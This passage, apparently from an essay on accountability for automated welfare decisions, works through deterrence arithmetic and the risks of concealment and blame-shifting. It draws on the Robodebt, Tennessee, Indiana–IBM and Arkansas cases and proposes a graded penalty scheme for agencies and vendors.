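The gain disappears when F equals S ÷ p. Here that is $40 million ÷ 0.20 = $200 million, so the agency has to face a total cost of more than that. If it only has to repay the $40 million, it can expect to keep $40 million − 0.20 × $40 million = $32 million, so repayment alone leaves it most of the profit from breaking the rule.

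| Chance of being caught | Total cost that cancels the gain | Penalty on top of repaying $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $400 million | $360 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $160 million |
| 50% | $80 million | $40 million |
| 80% | $50 million | $10 million |

The table suggests that spending money on detection is usually better than threatening a larger penalty. A legislature is unlikely to take $160 million from a care agency but might well take $10 million. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) proposes a low-cost way to improve detection called prospective benchmarking. An agency has to reserve a random set of cases for people to decide without the algorithm, and anyone can then compare the two sets of results. If 5% of an agency's cuts are wrong, a random sample of 100 cuts will contain five wrong ones on average and has a 99.4% chance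 of containing at least one. One wrong cut does not prove a breach, but an inspector can use it to decide where to look.

The sum also assumes that whoever gains from the cuts pays later, which is often false in government. Ministers hoped in 2015 that the package containing Robodebt would save $1.7 billion over five years. The bill for the second settlement arrived in 2026, under a different government. A penalty of any size will not deter decision-makers if it is paid eleven years later from somebody else's budget. Quick consequences, such as having to reverse an invalid decision within days, should affect their behaviour more.

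### Who pays an agency's fine

Suppose a regulator fines a care agency $3 million. The agency supports 5,000 people at an average of $30,000 a year each and has no reserve. Unless it can cut something else, it has to take the money from its care budget, where it would have supported 100 people for a year. The fine goes to the treasury, and people who had nothing to do with the breach lose their aides. If the legislature prevents this by adding $3 million to the agency's budget, the government is returning the money it collected.

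Payments to the people who lost care are better, since the money at least reaches them. But compensation can also reduce the care budget, so it should come from the central treasury. To keep some pressure on the agency, the treasury could recover part of the cost from money meant for new software, consultants or senior managers' bonuses, but it should not be allowed to take money meant for care.

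Public agencies that are exempt from fines should still face serious penalties. A court or regulator can bar an agency from using the tool, make it explain the breach publicly, or appoint someone to manage the repair. These measures also cost money, but they are harder to pass on to clients than a fine is. Private insurers and software companies are different because their owners profit from the breach. A fine can take that profit away, and regulators can watch whether the company tries to recover the money through higher premiums.

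### Do heavy penalties backfire?

One objection to heavy penalties is that agencies will avoid useful tools if a mistake could ruin them. After Robodebt, the Australian Public Service Commission warned against "freezing innovation" in this way. It also stressed that nobody had broken the code of conduct by having an idea, only through what they did or failed to do afterwards. Penalties can follow the same principle. An agency that tested its tool, kept its override working and corrected errors quickly should have to repair the harm but not be punished for it. The cost of a good tool would then be fairly predictable, and agencies should avoid any tool they can afford only without safeguards.

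The risk of concealment is more serious. If the penalty is $200 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding a breach has an expected cost of $40 million. An agency that reports the breach and repays $40 million loses the same amount, even with no other penalty. If it also had to pay a fine, hiding the breach would be cheaper. So an agency that reports itself promptly should owe only the repair, while one that hides a breach should face a penalty well above the break-even figure of $200 million. Better detection would also help by raising the expected cost of hiding a breach.

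Robodebt officials misled the Ombudsman without the threat of a huge fine, apparently out of embarrassment and loyalty to a minister, so low penalties do not guarantee honesty either. DEWR told the Ombudsman about the unlawful cancellations itself, but not until 4 December 2024, five months after pausing them. The Ombudsman also criticised a significant delay before the pause. A reporting deadline of perhaps 14 days would prevent an agency from claiming credit for such a late report. Staff are often the first to know about a breach, so those who report one to an outside body also need protection.

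The third objection is that managers will pass the blame down. An assessor who fears a lawsuit might approve whatever the computer produces, since the computer's answer is easy to defend. The Australian Public Service Commission found that some junior and front-line Robodebt staff had raised proper concerns but their seniors had not listened. A sensible rule would protect staff from liability for any honest decision to accept or change a result. It would reserve personal penalties for people who had the power to stop the breach, knew about it or recklessly ignored it, and let it continue. These penalties should still apply after a person resigns, or the most senior people will often escape them.

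### Duties on vendors and agencies

The AI Act gives vendors and the agencies that use their systems different duties on human oversight, because vendors know the code and agencies know how their staff use it. Both face the same maximum fine, unless the agency is a public body in a country that exempts public bodies from fines.

Dividing responsibility between an agency and its vendor becomes a problem when each blames the other. The plaintiffs in Tennessee sued the state, which has the legal duty to run Medicaid properly, rather than Deloitte, which built the computer system. The same risk arises when an agency hands decisions to contractors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the oversight of Australia's private employment providers ineffective, even though their reports of missed tasks could start the process of ending a person's payment. An applicant should be able to claim her full loss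 from the agency without having to work out whether a coding error, a bad setting or a careless contractor caused it. The agency can then recover the vendor's share.

Indiana's dispute with IBM shows that a state can recover money from a contractor, but that it can take years. The state hired IBM in 2006 to modernise its welfare system under a contract worth about $1.3 billion, and ended the contract in 2009 after widespread complaints about delays and errors. The two sides sued each other. In 2017 a court ordered IBM to pay a net $78 million, and the state's highest court upheld most of the ruling in 2019. The money went to the state, and the case paid nothing to families who had lost benefits.

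A better contract would require the vendor to report any known fault within days, hand over the material needed to find affected people, and pay for reopening their cases if its code was to blame. If the Arkansas contract had included such terms, the company that left diabetes out of the formula would have had to pay to find everyone affected. A vendor that hid a fault could be barred from public contracts for a few years. For that threat to be credible, the agency must first have a copy of the system or another way to assess people, because otherwise it cannot drop the vendor.

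### A graded scheme

The proposed scheme below combines the earlier three-point harm scale with the agency's degree of fault. In every case, however innocent the mistake, the agency first restores the right service, repays what people lost and looks for others with the same problem. The table shows the further consequences that should follow, and each box includes everything to its left.

| The agency's conduct | Harm grade 1 | Harm grade 2 | Harm grade 3 |
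|---|---|---|---|
| It kept every safeguard, but the tool still erred | Nothing further if it corrects the fault on time | A public account of the fault | No use of the tool for the affected groups until an outsider confirms the repair |
| It left out a safeguard | A public finding and a deadline to comply | Adverse decisions are invalid, and compensation covers distress | Suspension of the tool, and an outside monitor |
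| Senior people knew of the breach and let it continue, or hid it | A public finding that names them | Invalid decisions, a fixed payment to everyone affected, and a ban on similar posts for those responsible | Suspension, an outside administrator for the repair, personal damages and referral to prosecutors |

Private insurers and vendors should also face fines in the lower two rows, equal to the gain from the breach divided by a realistic chance of detection. Public agencies don't need a separate fine because the fixed payment already penalizes them. If 4,000 people each receive $2,500, the agency pays $10 million, all of it to the people affected.

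A rule that voids decisions made without the required safeguards should apply only to adverse decisions, because otherwise people who had rightly gained support would lose it. A drafter could write: "An adverse decision made without a required safeguard has no effect. The person's earlier service continues, or resumes within two working days, until the agency makes a valid decision. A new applicant receives temporary support. A decision in the person's favour remains valid."

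The 964 Australian cancellations would fall in the middle row because the department left out the human judgment that the law required. Losing an income is at least grade 2 harm, or grade 3 for anyone it made homeless. Robodebt belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. Suppose Joan Pike's agency cut her hours without the review that should have come first. She could fall on a bad day or have to move into a nursing home, so the harm is grade 3. Her 24 hours would return within two working days without an appeal. The agency would also have to stop using the points table until its monitor was satisfied that an officer was checking such cuts before they took effect.
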